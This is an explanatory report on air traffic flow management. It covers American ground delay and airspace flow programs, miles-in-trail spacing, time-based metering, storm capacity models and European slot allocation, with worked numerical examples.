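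Ration by schedule is fair in the sense that the timetable sets each flight's place in the queue, and an airline cannot improve that place by changing what it reports. Flights late in a busy period still wait longest, as the eighth flight does in the example. The rules also make no distinction between an aircraft with 50 seats and one with 300. A large airline can compensate by giving its better slots to its most important flights, but an operator with one flight in the program has no other slot to swap.

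Many business and charter flights have no published timetable and file their plans at short notice, sometimes after a program is under way. Traffic managers call these flights pop-ups, and the FAA's *FSM 9.0 Training Guide* describes them as a major challenge to the programs' efficiency. The Command Center can reserve slots for pop-ups to keep too many aircraft from arriving, but the airport loses landings if nobody claims those slots.

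According to NBAA, since 2011 the FAA has reserved some slots for pop-ups, which are flights filed after a program begins. It bases the number on how many pop-ups past programs had, and reserves fewer slots than under one of the older methods. The software first assigns a pop-up the average delay of the flights due in the same quarter-hour, then looks for the next open reserved slot. If the average is 40 minutes and the next open slot is 25 minutes after that, the flight waits 65 minutes. NBAA believes late filers can end up with excessive delays, and urges its members to file before a program begins.

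The rule is severe because if pop-ups waited less than other flights, operators could reduce their delay by filing late, and the Command Center would again be planning without knowing about flights that operators had already decided to make. Taking off under visual rules and asking for an instrument clearance in the air doesn't avoid the delay, because those flights also count as pop-ups. But the rule treats an operator who held back a plan the same as one whose passenger decided to travel an hour ago.

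## How do controllers space out traffic that is already flying?

A ground delay program can hold flights at the gate, but by the time a sector gets too busy, many of the aircraft heading for it have already taken off. American controllers space these aircraft out either by distance (miles-in-trail) or by time (metering). Metering should waste less capacity, and the FAA's policy is to prefer it. But it depends on software that controllers trust and on neighbouring facilities working together, and many facilities have been slow to adopt it.

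### Turning a distance into a rate

A miles-in-trail restriction covers aircraft that have something in common, such as a destination, a route, an altitude or a point they will all cross. Its effect on the flow is easy to work out:

aircraft per hour = speed in knots / spacing in nautical miles

At 480 knots an aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute. A gap of 20 miles therefore lasts 2.5 minutes and lets 24 aircraft an hour past a point. The FAA requires more justification as the spacing grows:

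| Spacing (nautical miles) | Minutes between aircraft at 480 knots | Aircraft per hour | What the requesting facility needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 48 | The other facility's agreement, for up to four hours |
| 20 | 2.5 | 24 | The Command Center's approval |
| 25 | 3.1 | 19 | Approval, and an area marked out in the traffic software that captures the affected flights |
| 40 | 5 | 12 | All of that, a conference with the Command Center, and an explanation to its own general manager |

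The rate also depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground. If a headwind cuts that speed to 400 knots, the same 20-mile gap allows only 20 aircraft an hour. Controllers can set the gap in minutes instead, but they normally do so only where they have no radar or where aircraft are weaving around storms.

To open up a gap, controllers slow an aircraft down, turn it off its route for a while or make it circle. The delay builds up along the queue, because each aircraft has to stay behind the one ahead. A model that Wieland helped develop at MITRE calculates delay in this way, from each flight to the next. In its simplest form the rule is:

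crossing time = the later of (the aircraft's own estimated time) and (the previous aircraft's crossing time + the required gap)

Suppose ten aircraft arrive at 480 knots, 10 miles apart, and the restriction is 20 miles. The second must be delayed 1.25 minutes, the third 2.5 and the tenth 11.25. Slowing from 480 to 440 knots for 200 miles absorbs only a little more than two minutes, so the rest of the delay has to come from turns and circling, which take up controllers' time.

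### How a restriction spreads upstream

If a centre can't create all the required spacing in its own airspace, it asks the centre upstream to deliver aircraft already spaced. That centre may in turn ask the next one upstream to do part of the spacing. In a 2014 NASA study, *Development of Miles-in-Trail Passback Restrictions for Air Traffic Management*, Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco simulated how the required spacing changes from one centre to the next.

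They grow wherever streams merge. If two equal streams meet at a point where the limit is 20 miles, controllers take one aircraft from each in turn, so each stream has to arrive with 40 miles between its aircraft. For steady traffic, the general rule is:

spacing on a stream = spacing at the merge / the stream's share of the traffic

If aircraft in the combined flow must be 20 miles apart, a stream that supplies a third of the traffic needs 60 miles between its aircraft. If that stream is itself made up of smaller ones, those may need even wider spacing.

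The study also used real traffic from 22 August 2012, with a 30-mile restriction on eastbound flights over Aberdeen, South Dakota. When the upstream centres had to deliver perfectly spaced aircraft, the model required 55 miles between flights from San Francisco and 50 between flights from Los Angeles. At 480 knots, a 55-mile spacing allows fewer than nine aircraft an hour.

A flight still on the ground has to join one of these streams, so its centre may hold it there until there is a gap. A crowded sector over the Dakotas can therefore delay a departure in California. In the simulation, however, aircraft already in the air absorbed most of the delay.

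Passing the restriction back did not always help. The restriction added 821 minutes of total delay when applied only at Aberdeen, and 1,225 minutes when passed back with no slack. When the model let aircraft lose two minutes in the air before each boundary and up to 15 on the ground before departure, the total fell to 769 minutes, only 6 per cent less than with no pass-back. These results come from a single four-hour scenario, and Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco accept that its traffic may have been lighter than the traffic that leads controllers to impose 30 miles. Pass-back also moves the work of delaying aircraft away from the sector whose controllers are short of time, and total delay doesn't measure that benefit.

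### What a fixed distance wastes

The same distance applies to every aircraft in a stream, regardless of traffic at the merge. If two streams each have a 40-mile restriction, each can supply 12 aircraft an hour, and together they fill the 24 places available. If one stream sends only six, the other is still limited to 12, and six places go unused.

In another of the NASA simulations, ten aircraft left San Francisco at two-minute intervals and ten left Los Angeles at one-minute intervals. The best sequence spaced some of the San Francisco aircraft 60 miles apart and others 20 miles apart, with an average of 38. The model rounded the average down to a single restriction of 35 miles, which was too much for some pairs and too little for others.

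Centres usually request the same spacing they used before, although according to Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco the right value is very sensitive to the traffic. On 3 July 2012, because of traffic volume in an en route sector, the Minneapolis centre asked Denver to keep eastbound jets over Aberdeen 40 miles apart for more than eleven hours, from mid-morning until late evening. That allowed about 12 jets an hour, and the sector probably did not need the same limit the whole time.

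The end time of a restriction can also be wrong for centres further upstream. In the August simulation, the restriction at Aberdeen ran until 20:00, but the restriction on the San Francisco stream could end at 18:46 because later flights would reach Aberdeen after 20:00. A centre that copied the 20:00 end time would have spaced out traffic for 74 minutes longer than necessary. The FAA requires facilities to keep reviewing their restrictions and to cancel them if necessary, but that depends on someone having time to do it.

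### Giving each aircraft a time

The FAA's metering software is called Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM). Under the FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)*, facilities must use it in preference to miles-in-trail as far as is feasible. It works as follows:

1. The software estimates when each aircraft will reach a chosen point, from its flight plan, the wind forecast and other data.
2. It puts the aircraft in order and gives each one a scheduled time, delaying an aircraft only if it would otherwise arrive too close behind the one ahead.
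3. Controllers see how much time each aircraft has to lose. They typically use speed changes and small turns, according to IATA's *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US*, a paper from the airlines' trade association.

Suppose streams A and B merge at a point that can take one aircraft every 2.5 minutes. Under miles-in-trail, aircraft in each stream must stay at least 40 miles, or 5 minutes, apart. The table shows times at the merge and delays in minutes.

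| Aircraft | Estimated time | Time with miles-in-trail | Delay | Time with metering | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 0 | 12:00 | 0 |
| A2 | 12:01 | 12:05 | 4 | 12:02:30 | 1.5 |
| A3 | 12:02 | 12:10 | 8 | 12:05 | 3 |
| B1 | 12:10 | 12:12:30 | 2.5 | 12:10 | 0 |
| B2 | 12:11 | 12:15 | 4 | 12:12:30 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 18.5 | | 6 |

Miles-in-trail made stream A leave gaps for B's aircraft before there were any to fill them. Because nobody had coordinated the two streams, A3 and B1 still reached the merge together, and B1 had to wait. The example uses uneven streams on purpose, because both methods would have given the same times if the streams had been equal and had happened to alternate.

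Metering can also spread a delay over a longer distance. An aircraft that has to lose six minutes over 400 miles can slow from 480 to about 430 knots. Over 100 miles it would have to slow to about 325 knots, which is too slow for an airliner at cruising height, so controllers would have to turn it or make it circle. TBFM can therefore set extra crossing times at points along the route. These points can be as much as 400 nautical miles from the edge of the airspace around the destination, according to AINonline's *FAA Deploys New Time Based Air Traffic Metering System* (2013).

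Flights from nearby airports join the queue after the software has scheduled aircraft from further away. Facilities use TBFM to find each nearby flight a place in the sequence and calculate its release time, and some towers can do this electronically. As in a ground delay program, passengers on short flights do much of their waiting before take-off.

The software can assign more airborne delay than sector controllers can handle, so staff in the centre have to watch the delay and step in when that happens.

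### Evidence from Philadelphia and Houston

*Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor* (Farley, Landry and colleagues, 2005) describes a live test in November 2004 with flights to Philadelphia. Until then the FAA had used metering only for arrivals, at nine airports. In the test, traffic managers at the Boston, Cleveland, New York and Washington centres used a NASA prototype to set release times for departures up to 450 miles from Philadelphia. The researchers compared the test periods with control periods, such as the same hours a week earlier.

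Airborne delay was significantly lower with metering, and no aircraft had to circle during several periods when circling was normal. Total trip delay did not rise, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from moving delay from the air to the ground.

The delay charts cover only four days, weather and traffic could have differed between those days, and some of the researchers worked for the organisation that built the prototype. The test also metered only departures. Controllers did not have to get airborne aircraft to a point at a set time, a task that caused much of the trouble later. Farley and colleagues expected metering to help most where flows merge, but the FAA then used it only in less congested regions such as the West and South.

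The later evidence is mixed. Aviation Today's *FAA Deploys Next Generation Time Based Air Traffic System* (2013) reports that the FAA predicted TBFM would cut airborne delay by 2 per cent. At Houston, where the FAA introduced metering together with new descent routes, MITRE estimated that airlines would save $6.1 million a year in fuel, near the bottom of its expected range of $5.8 million to $16.7 million. MITRE also found that TBFM might be adding to delays, but its estimate did not include the cost of those delays.

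### Why facilities were slow to use it

In 1996 the FAA began moving from spacing aircraft by distance to spacing them by time, using a NASA-designed system called the Traffic Management Advisor. The system had reached all 20 en route centres by 2008, but its use was optional. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM) replaced it between 2010 and 2013. *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2015) reports that by 2015 the FAA had spent more than $675 million on these tools over more than 15 years. The auditors visited seven en route centres and seven of the facilities that handle traffic near airports, and found that use was fragmented and inconsistent.

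Many controllers did not trust the system's times. The timer showing how much delay an aircraft still had to absorb could change erratically, and staff turned the system off or ignored it in bad weather. Controllers at six of the seven centres said the system increased their workload, partly because they often had to space aircraft by time for one airport and by distance for another. In two safety reports, controllers linked distraction and a reported loss of separation to switching from distance-based to time-based spacing in heavy traffic.

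The FAA also had no national course on using the tools to sequence aircraft, so facilities relied mainly on informal instruction, and some traffic managers taught themselves. Three facilities had a working system but nobody assigned to run it.

A centre that uses metering to spread delay over several hundred miles also needs the centres upstream to use compatible settings and hit the scheduled times. Oakland could not rely on Los Angeles, Salt Lake City or Seattle to do this. Upstream controllers do extra work for an airport outside their area, and the benefit goes mostly to others, which may help explain their reluctance. Miles-in-trail requires much less cooperation, since one centre only has to ask another to keep aircraft a given number of miles apart.

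The auditors did not choose their facilities at random, so the proportions may not hold nationally. But the FAA's own review in 2014 found similar problems and listed 45 improvements. The agency then promised a 90-minute online course for controllers and a seven-day course for traffic managers, which it expected to complete in December 2017.

Metering has made less progress close to the runway. At four of the seven facilities near airports, controllers complained that aircraft arrived from the centres too close together, and they had to turn some off the efficient new descent routes to separate them. The FAA planned to start extending metering to the runway in 2018, then moved the date to 2019. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the FAA had deferred the tool and set no new date. An upgrade to TBFM at the en route centres was also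 15 months late. FAA officials blamed the pandemic, which kept the team from visiting sites for nearly two years, as well as problems with staffing at Philadelphia and with redesigning the airspace between there and Newark.

Some connections between facilities have improved. According to an FAA progress summary from 2024 or earlier, metering across centre boundaries was complete for Atlanta and Charlotte, and Oakland could by then schedule flights into the Los Angeles centre's system. Extending metering of Los Angeles arrivals into Oakland's airspace was still being planned.

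TBFM was part of NextGen, the FAA's programme to modernise air traffic control. AVweb's *NextGen Program Falls Significantly Short Report Finds* reports the inspector general's estimate that the programme had delivered about 16 per cent of its expected benefits, though that figure covers far more than metering. The FAA closed the NextGen office on 31 December 2025. The FAA's *NextGen Final Report 2025* (2025) lists TBFM as deployed at all 20 en route centres and adapted for towers and approach facilities at major airports. TBFM had reached all 20 by 2013, two years before the auditors found controllers ignoring it. Under the current order, a facility that cannot use TBFM must give the Command Center its reasons and log them.

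## How is traffic steered around airspace that storms have closed?

Metering and miles-in-trail space out aircraft on open routes. A line of thunderstorms can close routes, because airliners fly around storm cells. The Command Center then has to judge how much traffic the remaining airspace can take, hold some flights on the ground and reroute others. It usually has to decide hours ahead, using a weather forecast that may be wrong.

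### What a storm does to a sector

A storm that covers half a sector can cut the sector's capacity by more than half, because each remaining aircraft takes more work. *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather* (Cho, Welch and Underhill, 2011) traces the extra work to three causes. The aircraft are squeezed into less space, so they come into conflict more often. The controller has to steer them around the storm cells and keep watching where they go. Handoffs take longer because the two sectors' controllers have more to agree on.

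Welch and colleagues added these effects to their fair-weather workload formula, which sums background work, recurring tasks, handoffs and conflicts:

workload = B + (r + 48F) × N / P + (h + 12F) × N / T + c × N² / (Q × (1 − F))

F is the share of the sector's volume that storms block, and 48 and 12 are seconds of extra work per aircraft. (The paper prints 45 for the first of these, but the multiplication beside it, 60 × 0.8, gives 48.)

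In fair weather, ten aircraft in a sector that takes six minutes to cross take up 64 per cent of the team's time, not counting conflicts. If storms block half of the sector and the crossing time stays the same, recurring tasks rise from 15 to 55 per cent of that time and handoffs from 39 to 56 per cent. With background work, the total is 121 per cent, which is more than the team can do. About five aircraft would then create as much work as ten did in fair weather, and any two of them would be twice as likely to come into conflict.

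In the full model, capacity falls steadily as the blocked share grows, then drops sharply to zero once storms cover more than about 80 per cent of the sector. There is little evidence for the sharp drop, because the researchers fitted the two extra times to 28 days of traffic at eight centres, and storms mostly covered less than half of a sector. Airlines or the Command Center may also have already kept some flights away, so the traffic that got through isn't a reliable measure of how much controllers could handle.

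Other storm models estimate how much of the normal traffic could still get through the gaps. According to Cho and colleagues, these models leave out the controllers' workload, so they could overestimate capacity where the gaps are wide enough but the controllers are too busy to use them all.

Welch and colleagues also simulated a warning for traffic managers. Up to two hours ahead, it showed one flag for sectors predicted to have 50 to 75 per cent of their fair-weather capacity and another for those predicted to have less than 50 per cent. Forecasts that far ahead change from one update to the next, so the software waited for up to three milder forecasts in a row before removing a flag. Using archived data, they judged the flags reasonably accurate and stable.

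### Counting traffic across a line

A storm usually affects many sectors at once and moves between them. Nobody can tell five hours ahead which sector a flight will enter to avoid a storm cell, so sector counts are a poor basis for planning. The FAA therefore counts traffic across a larger boundary. Staff draw a line or shape on the map, and software lists every flight due to cross it. Staff call this boundary a flow evaluation area while they are only monitoring it and a flow constrained area once airlines have to act on it. Hanson and colleagues describe these areas as a proxy for the capacity of all the sectors and airports that the flow affects.

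Filters determine which flights are included. In an example from the FAA's *Airspace Flow Program* (2008), a line in western Pennsylvania applies to flights between 12,000 and 60,000 feet that will land in the area of the New York or Boston centre. Lines in the Southeast select flights by heading instead.

The FAA calculates a normal hourly throughput for its regular lines. According to its *2023 AFP Guidebook* (2023), analysts take the 14 busiest days in a period and average the three busiest hours of each. This gives 165 flights an hour for OB1, a line in the Northeast, and 221 for JX5 in the Southeast. These figures measure how much traffic has crossed at busy times, which may be less than the airspace could take.

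Calculating the starting hourly figure for a new line takes about four hours, so staff who are short of time add up the four busiest half-hours in the forecast and divide by two. If those half-hours have 60, 58, 55 and 51 flights, the hourly figure is 112. Because this shortcut is based on how many flights are forecast to cross the line, it gives too low a starting point on a quiet day.

### Delaying only the flights that would cross

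The airspace flow program limits the rate at which flights cross one of these lines. It works like a ground delay program, including slot swaps, except that each slot is a time to cross the line instead of a time to land.

According to *Northeastern U.S. Airspace Flow Program (AFP)*, a brief from AOPA, the American association for private pilots and aircraft owners, the FAA introduced airspace flow programs in the Northeast on 5 June 2006. Before that, it dealt with storms between airports by running delay programs at several airports at once, which held the wrong flights. For example, if a storm sits over western Pennsylvania and the Command Center runs a delay program at Boston, a flight from Miami to Boston has to wait even though its route up the coast goes nowhere near the storm. A flight from Chicago to Hartford crosses the stormy airspace without delay, because Hartford has no program.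 A flow program delays the Chicago flight but not the Miami flight. It also stops a few busy airports from taking most of the delay.

AIN's *Expanded FAA program targets weather delays* (2007) reports that delays on bad-weather days at major north-eastern airports were 9 per cent lower in the programs' first year than in the year before, a reduction the FAA valued at about $100 million a year. Some of that drop may be due to the weather, because one summer's storms can be much worse than another's. After that first year, the FAA expanded the programs from 7 locations to 18.

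Airport delay programs are still used. If a flight is in both an airport program and an airspace program, the departure time from the airport program takes precedence. According to the 2023 guidebook, spreading delay fairly is not a consideration when staff combine the two.

### Waiting or going around

An airline with a flight in a flow program can accept the delay, cancel the flight, or file a new route that avoids the line. The detour burns more fuel at the airline's expense, but it frees a place in the queue. A flight in an airport delay program can't avoid the delay by rerouting, because every route ends at the same airport.

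A flight that leaves an airspace flow program loses its slot. The FAA's *Airspace Flow Program Best Practices* (2011) describes how an airline with other flights in the program can keep the slot by first swapping the flight to the end of the program, which gives its earlier slot to one of the others, and then filing the detour.

If an airline cancels a flight before the Command Center has set up the line for a program, it loses the slot, so the FAA advises airlines to wait until the flight is on the list. Staff may therefore plan a program around flights that airlines have already decided not to operate. The old ground delay software also encouraged airlines to withhold cancellations, but here they have reason to do so only until the line is in place.

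Working out new routes for hundreds of flights from scratch would take too long. The FAA's *Section 22. National Playbook* describes a collection of routes for common storm situations that the affected centres have agreed to in advance. The Command Center activates a set of these routes after talking to those centres, and reviews the whole collection every year.

Each coded departure route connects one pair of airports and has an eight-character code, according to the FAA's *Section 19. Coded Departure Routes*. The code for a route from Newark to Chicago O'Hare, for example, begins with EWRORD. If the pilot has the list on board and the operator has arranged to use it, the controller can clear the flight with the code instead of reading out the whole route.

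The centres and the Command Center combine all this in a severe weather avoidance plan. Under the FAA's *Section 16. Severe Weather Avoidance Plan (SWAP)*, a centre can list the routes it expects to lose and propose how to cope, and the Command Center turns this into a plan for all the facilities and airlines affected. The Command Center makes the final decision on traffic flows and reroutes. As far as possible, it must consider wider miles-in-trail spacing first, then advisories, reroutes, ground delay programs, flow programs and ground stops, in that order. Ground delay programs come before flow programs even though the FAA created flow programs to replace them in this role. One practical reason is that the software can fit a flow program around airport delays already in place, while a ground delay program issued later usually leaves gaps in the flow.

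### A storm afternoon in numbers

The FAA's published figures for OB1 make it possible to follow a program through. The traffic demand and the storm here are invented.

Suppose 140 flights an hour are due to cross OB1, and forecasters expect storms from 16:00 to 20:00. The 2011 guidance has no fixed formula for the rate, but the standard programs it describes cut normal throughput by 10 to 15 per cent for a low impact, 20 to 25 for a medium one and 30 to 35 for a high one. The Command Center expects a high impact and sets the rate at 115 flights an hour, about 30 per cent below the normal 165.

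If every flight waits its turn, the queue grows by 25 flights an hour and reaches 100 by 20:00. The rate then returns to 165, and the queue takes another four hours to clear. If 15 flights an hour detour while the program is cutting traffic, the queue grows by only 10 an hour:

| Plan | Longest queue (flights) | Queue clears | Total delay (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits | 100 | 24:00 | 24,000 |
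| 15 an hour detour | 40 | 21:36 | 6,720 |
| 15 an hour detour, normal rate from 19:00 | 30 | 20:12 | 3,780 |

Detouring about a tenth of the traffic removes nearly three quarters of the delay, because each flight that leaves the queue shortens the wait for every flight behind it. If each detour adds 25 minutes, the 60 detoured flights spend an extra 1,500 minutes in the air. Their airlines pay for the extra fuel, while most of the time saved goes to other flights, many of them operated by competitors.

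### When the forecast is wrong

The last row of the table shows the effect of a single hour. If the storms clear at 19:00 and the Command Center returns to the normal rate then, total delay falls by 2,940 minutes. The FAA gives a similar case from JX5. The storms were forecast to weaken at 23:00 UTC, but the program was due to run at a reduced rate until midnight. Going back to 221 flights an hour at 23:00 cut the delay by 2,546 minutes.

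According to the guidebook, staff usually have to decide five to six hours before the storm takes effect, mainly so that a north-eastern program can include flights from the West Coast before they leave. By default the program also exempts flights due to depart within 45 minutes, so a late decision leaves out many of the flights that will cause the overload.

The Command Center ran 601 flow programs between January 2018 and July 2022. It cancelled 416 of them (69 per cent) more than an hour before their planned end and extended only 28. The storms may often have been milder than forecast, but staff also have a reason to plan for too long. A program that runs too long wastes time on the ground, but one that ends too early leaves controllers with aircraft they have no room for. In the example, if the rate returns to 165 at 20:00 and the storms last until 21:00, 165 flights reach a line that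 can take 115 in that hour, and the extra 50 are already airborne.

If a storm grows faster than forecast, staff can set the first hour's rate at the number of flights already in the air and hold all other flights on the ground. This amounts to a ground stop, but each waiting flight gets a departure time.

The count of flights crossing the line can also be wrong. If a controller assigns an aircraft an altitude below the program's floor, the software may treat the descent as immediate and leave the aircraft out of the count, even though it will cross the line before descending. During a program on 13 January 2022, 929 aircraft crossed the line, but the software recorded 653. A manager using that figure might have let in more traffic to fill gaps that didn't exist.

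### Overload next door

Flights that go around a storm add to the traffic in the sectors beside it. If 15 detouring flights an hour enter a sector that already takes 40, and each flight takes 12 minutes to cross, the average number of aircraft in the sector rises from 8 to 11. That sector may also be handling aircraft swerving around the storm's edge.

The guidebook gives an example from the Midwest. The FAA sometimes marks an area as stormy and lets airlines choose their own way around it. If too few of them avoid the area, the FAA makes a route compulsory. When the area covers a particular east–west airway, most flights heading south-west from the New York and Washington areas file routes to the south of it, which often overloads the southern part of the Kansas City centre. Assigning some of these flights a set route further south has worked.

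During storms, facilities have to accept traffic that doesn't normally come their way, but this requirement doesn't come with extra controllers. Flights avoiding the Northeast often cross Canadian airspace, so the FAA asks the Canadian provider whether it has enough staff. The provider usually asks for set routes and wider spacing.

The Command Center can also put a second program on the route that flights use to avoid the first. The guidebook gives the example of a rocket launch that will close the routes off the Atlantic coast later in the day and push their traffic inland. It recommends starting a program on the Atlantic routes along with the inland ones. Flights that have to move inland then keep the right to swap slots, which they would lose if the software treated them as late filers.

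### Letting airlines rank their routes

The FAA's *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014) describes a more systematic way to handle detours. The Command Center can draw separate lines for traffic through the storm, to the north of it and to the south, each with its own capacity. Airlines send a list of acceptable routes for each flight and rate how undesirable each route is in equivalent minutes of ground delay. In one example, a flight from Denver to Washington has seven options, rated from 0 to 120 minutes. The two least desirable require 45 minutes' notice, presumably because the aircraft needs more fuel.

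Ball (2018) uses a simpler example with three routes that cost the airline 0, 15 and 40. If the delays on them are 50, 20 and 0 minutes, adding delay to cost gives 50, 35 and 40, so the flight takes the second route. If earlier flights have filled more of that route and its delay is 30 minutes, its total rises to 45 and the flight takes the third. A flow program leaves the airline to guess how many other flights will detour, whereas this program stops assigning flights to the route around the storm when it is full.

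The Command Center still decides how much traffic each line can take, so the method is limited by the accuracy of its storm forecast and by what airlines disclose. The FAA's circular says that submitting a list never puts an airline at a disadvantage, but Estes and Ball (2019), in *Alternative resource allocation mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*, found that the design can discourage airlines from reporting their options accurately and can assign too much delay even when staff have chosen the right settings.

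## How does Europe assign take-off times, and who is charged with the delay?

Europe uses regulations for both crowded airports and crowded airspace, while the American Command Center has a different kind of program for each. Software assigns each flight a calculated take-off time (CTOT), but people set the limit on the flow and record a reason for it. That reason determines whether the delay is counted as a staff shortage, a storm or a strike.

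### From a request to a list of slots

The flow manager in a national control centre usually initiates a regulation. According to Pierre's account of the Network Manager's handbook, the flow manager first looks for a better alternative, then agrees with the Network Manager which traffic to limit, for how long, at what rate and why. The Network Manager's staff can also propose a regulation, but the local flow manager has the final say, including on whether to change or cancel it.

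The rate can differ from the sector's declared capacity. If a sector can take 40 flights an hour but the regulation covers only flights to one airport, the rate might be 15.

A regulation does not delay flights already in the air when it starts, flights from airports outside both the Network Manager's area and the neighbouring states that cooperate with it, or flights with an exemption. These flights still use up places in the sector, so the remaining flights wait longer.

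The slot allocation software, called CASA, divides the period into slots. For example, four hours at 28 flights an hour gives 112 slots, about two minutes apart. Filing a flight plan counts as requesting a slot. CASA lists the flights by the time they plan to enter the regulated airspace and assigns them slots in roughly that order. An American ground delay program ranks flights by their published timetable instead.

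### One flight through the system

Suppose a sector is limited to 30 entries an hour, or one every two minutes. A flight plans to take off at 09:24 and enter the sector 40 minutes later, at 10:04. Eight flights due before it have already slipped into the slots from 10:04 to 10:18, so it gets the 10:20 slot. If it needs 14 minutes to taxi, its times change like this:

| | Planned | With the regulation |
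|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gate | 09:10 | 09:26 |
| Takes off | 09:24 | 09:40 |
| Enters the sector | 10:04 | 10:20 |

CASA sends the CTOT to the airline and the control tower two hours before the flight's planned departure from the gate, here at 07:10. Until then the slot is provisional. If another airline files a plan at 06:30 for a flight due in the sector at 10:02, that flight can go ahead of the example flight, which then moves back to 10:22. After 07:10 no other flight can take the example flight's slot unless staff change the regulation and recalculate the list.

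This slightly favours long flights. A flight that leaves its gate at 07:10 for the same sector gets a firm slot at 05:10, two hours before the short flight does. Operators who file late have to fit around that slot.

CASA also checks every minute whether it can give a flight an earlier slot, for instance because an airline has cancelled another flight. If the crew has closed the doors and is ready to leave early, the tower can report this, and the flight then gets preference when an earlier slot opens. Most flights get the earlier slot automatically, though an airline can ask to be offered it first, and may then refuse.

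Staff also move flights to earlier times by hand. They look for flights with long delays and check whether every sector on the route has room at the earlier time. A separate procedure helps short flights whose delay is out of proportion to their flying time, if they will enter the sector within 30 minutes. When network conditions allow, the Network Manager aims to save at least 10 to 15 per cent of the delay through such interventions.

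Reporting a problem can add to a flight's delay. If the example flight develops a fault and can't leave until 10:00, it needs a new slot, and most of the later ones may already belong to other flights. The Network Manager therefore holds back about 5 per cent of the slots, or 2 of the 30 in each hour, for flights whose plans change after they receive a CTOT. It releases them to everyone two and a quarter hours before the slot time. This reduces the double penalty that American airlines complained about before 1998, but a flight may still be delayed for longer than the fault required.

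A European airline also gains less from cancelling a flight than an American airline, which keeps the cancelled flight's slot. In Europe, CASA offers the slot to whichever flight can use it, possibly a competitor's. Pierre urges airlines to cancel early, rightly noting that they all benefit, but the airline that cancels gets only part of that benefit.

### Fifteen minutes of tolerance

The example flight may take off between 09:35 and 09:50, from 5 minutes before its CTOT to 10 minutes after. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic provider, explains that this window mainly lets controllers deal with congestion at the airport. A tower with a dozen aircraft waiting for one runway can't get each of them off at an exact minute. EU law leaves the local air traffic unit to manage the tolerance (EUR-Lex).

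A flight that can't make its window can get an extension of up to ten minutes, normally only once, if the Network Manager finds that the later time won't overload any regulated place on the route. Otherwise the airline has to report a delay and take another slot. If the aircraft doesn't appear in the air when expected, the software first moves the flight's forecast to a later time and then suspends the flight, which should not take off until it has a new take-off time.

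### When two regulations apply to one flight

A flight from Stockholm to Madrid may cross several regulated sectors. CASA works out the delay under each regulation and applies the longest, which the manual calls the most penalising. It then forces the flight into the other regulated sectors at the times the delayed flight will reach them.

Suppose the example flight also needs to cross a second regulated sector, which would delay it by 35 minutes. It now takes off at 09:59 and enters the first sector at 10:39. It can no longer use its 10:20 slot there, and the first sector has to accept it at 10:39 even if the slots around that time are full. One such flight hardly matters, but if a strict limit in one place delays twenty flights by the same amount, they can arrive together somewhere else.

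The Network Manager can prevent this by linking two regulations, so that a flight's take-off time has to meet both limits. Pierre gives the example of a low limit on departures from German airports between 06:00 and 09:00 and another on arrivals at Tenerife South from 12:00 to 16:00. The first regulation delays holiday flights so that they bunch up in the second, even though the places are thousands of kilometres apart.

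Staff link regulations one pair at a time. The software can also link a regulation to every other one in Europe, but the manual reserves this for cases such as strikes, runway visibility limits and completely closed airspace. If too many regulations are linked this way, they compete with each other and produce odd results.

During a strike, staff can also set a delay threshold. A flight facing a longer delay receives a provisional time, and the software releases the slot unless the airline confirms within 20 minutes that it still wants to fly. This prevents flights that airlines would rather cancel from holding places in a long queue.

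### More aircraft than the regulation allowed

Over-delivery happens when more aircraft enter a regulated sector than the rate allows. Pierre distinguishes it from an overload, in which a controller reports having had to handle so much more traffic than expected that it endangered safety. A sector regulated at 25 aircraft an hour can receive 28 without trouble if the team could have managed 35. An overload can also occur at exactly the permitted rate if the aircraft arrive all at once.

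The take-off window alone allows a lot of bunching. In the example sector, flights have entry slots every two minutes, and each may be up to 5 minutes early or 10 minutes late, so eight flights could enter in the same minute without breaking a rule. Between 10:00 and 11:00 the sector could receive up to 38 flights instead of 30, because flights with slots from 09:50 could be late and flights with slots up to 11:04 could be early.

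That is the extreme case. If every flight took off at a random moment in its window, independently of the others, the hourly count would usually stay within three of 30. But a runway queue at a large airport delays many flights together, and a strong tailwind brings a stream of flights in early.

Other causes lie outside the window:

- Flights delayed by a stricter regulation elsewhere arrive at times when the sector's slots are already full.
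- Flights from outside the area arrive when their own schedules bring them. *ATFM Regulations*, a reference article on the subject, describes this limit as more serious towards the edges of the area.
- If another centre cancels its regulation, it can release a bunch of flights that had been waiting for it. The same article recommends watching the traffic constantly or asking the Network Manager to help.
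- A delay can push flights towards the hour when part of their route closes, for example for military flying. CASA limits the delay so that they get through in time, and they may all arrive just before the closure.
- When supervisors merge regulated sectors, the merged sector inherits aircraft that entered at the higher combined rate. If three sectors are due to merge at 10:00, the manual advises switching to the lower limit at about 09:50, so that some of those aircraft can leave first.

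If staff see flights bunching, they can extend the regulation, link it to the one causing the problem, or delete unused slots so that CASA can't fill them. The manual lists these remedies but not how often over-delivery happens. A count alone would be of limited use, because one extra aircraft in an hour counts the same as fifteen under the definition.

Local flow managers can also monitor occupancy, with one limit for short peaks and another for sustained traffic, but the Network Manager bases its decisions on forecast entries.

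### Delaying a few flights and sparing the rest

A regulation can delay more flights than necessary when a peak is short. Suppose 36 flights, evenly spaced, are due to enter a sector between 10:00 and 11:00, but the sector can take only 30. If CASA spaced them two minutes apart, it would delay every flight but the first, by up to about 12 minutes and by 210 minutes in total. If the flow manager instead delayed the last six by 20 minutes each, the total would be 120 minutes and the other 30 flights would leave on time. This only works if the next hour has room for the six.

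For peaks of an hour or an hour and a half, the Network Manager can use a cherry-pick regulation, in which the flow manager delays only selected flights. The flow manager picks flights that make the traffic complicated, such as one climbing through the main stream, so removing three may help more than you would expect from the entry count alone. No picked flight may wait more than 20 minutes, and the flow manager must choose it at least 30 minutes before it is due to leave the gate. Flights that already have a calculated take-off time (CTOT) are normally left out. If one airline has several flights in the peak, the manual suggests letting it choose which to delay.

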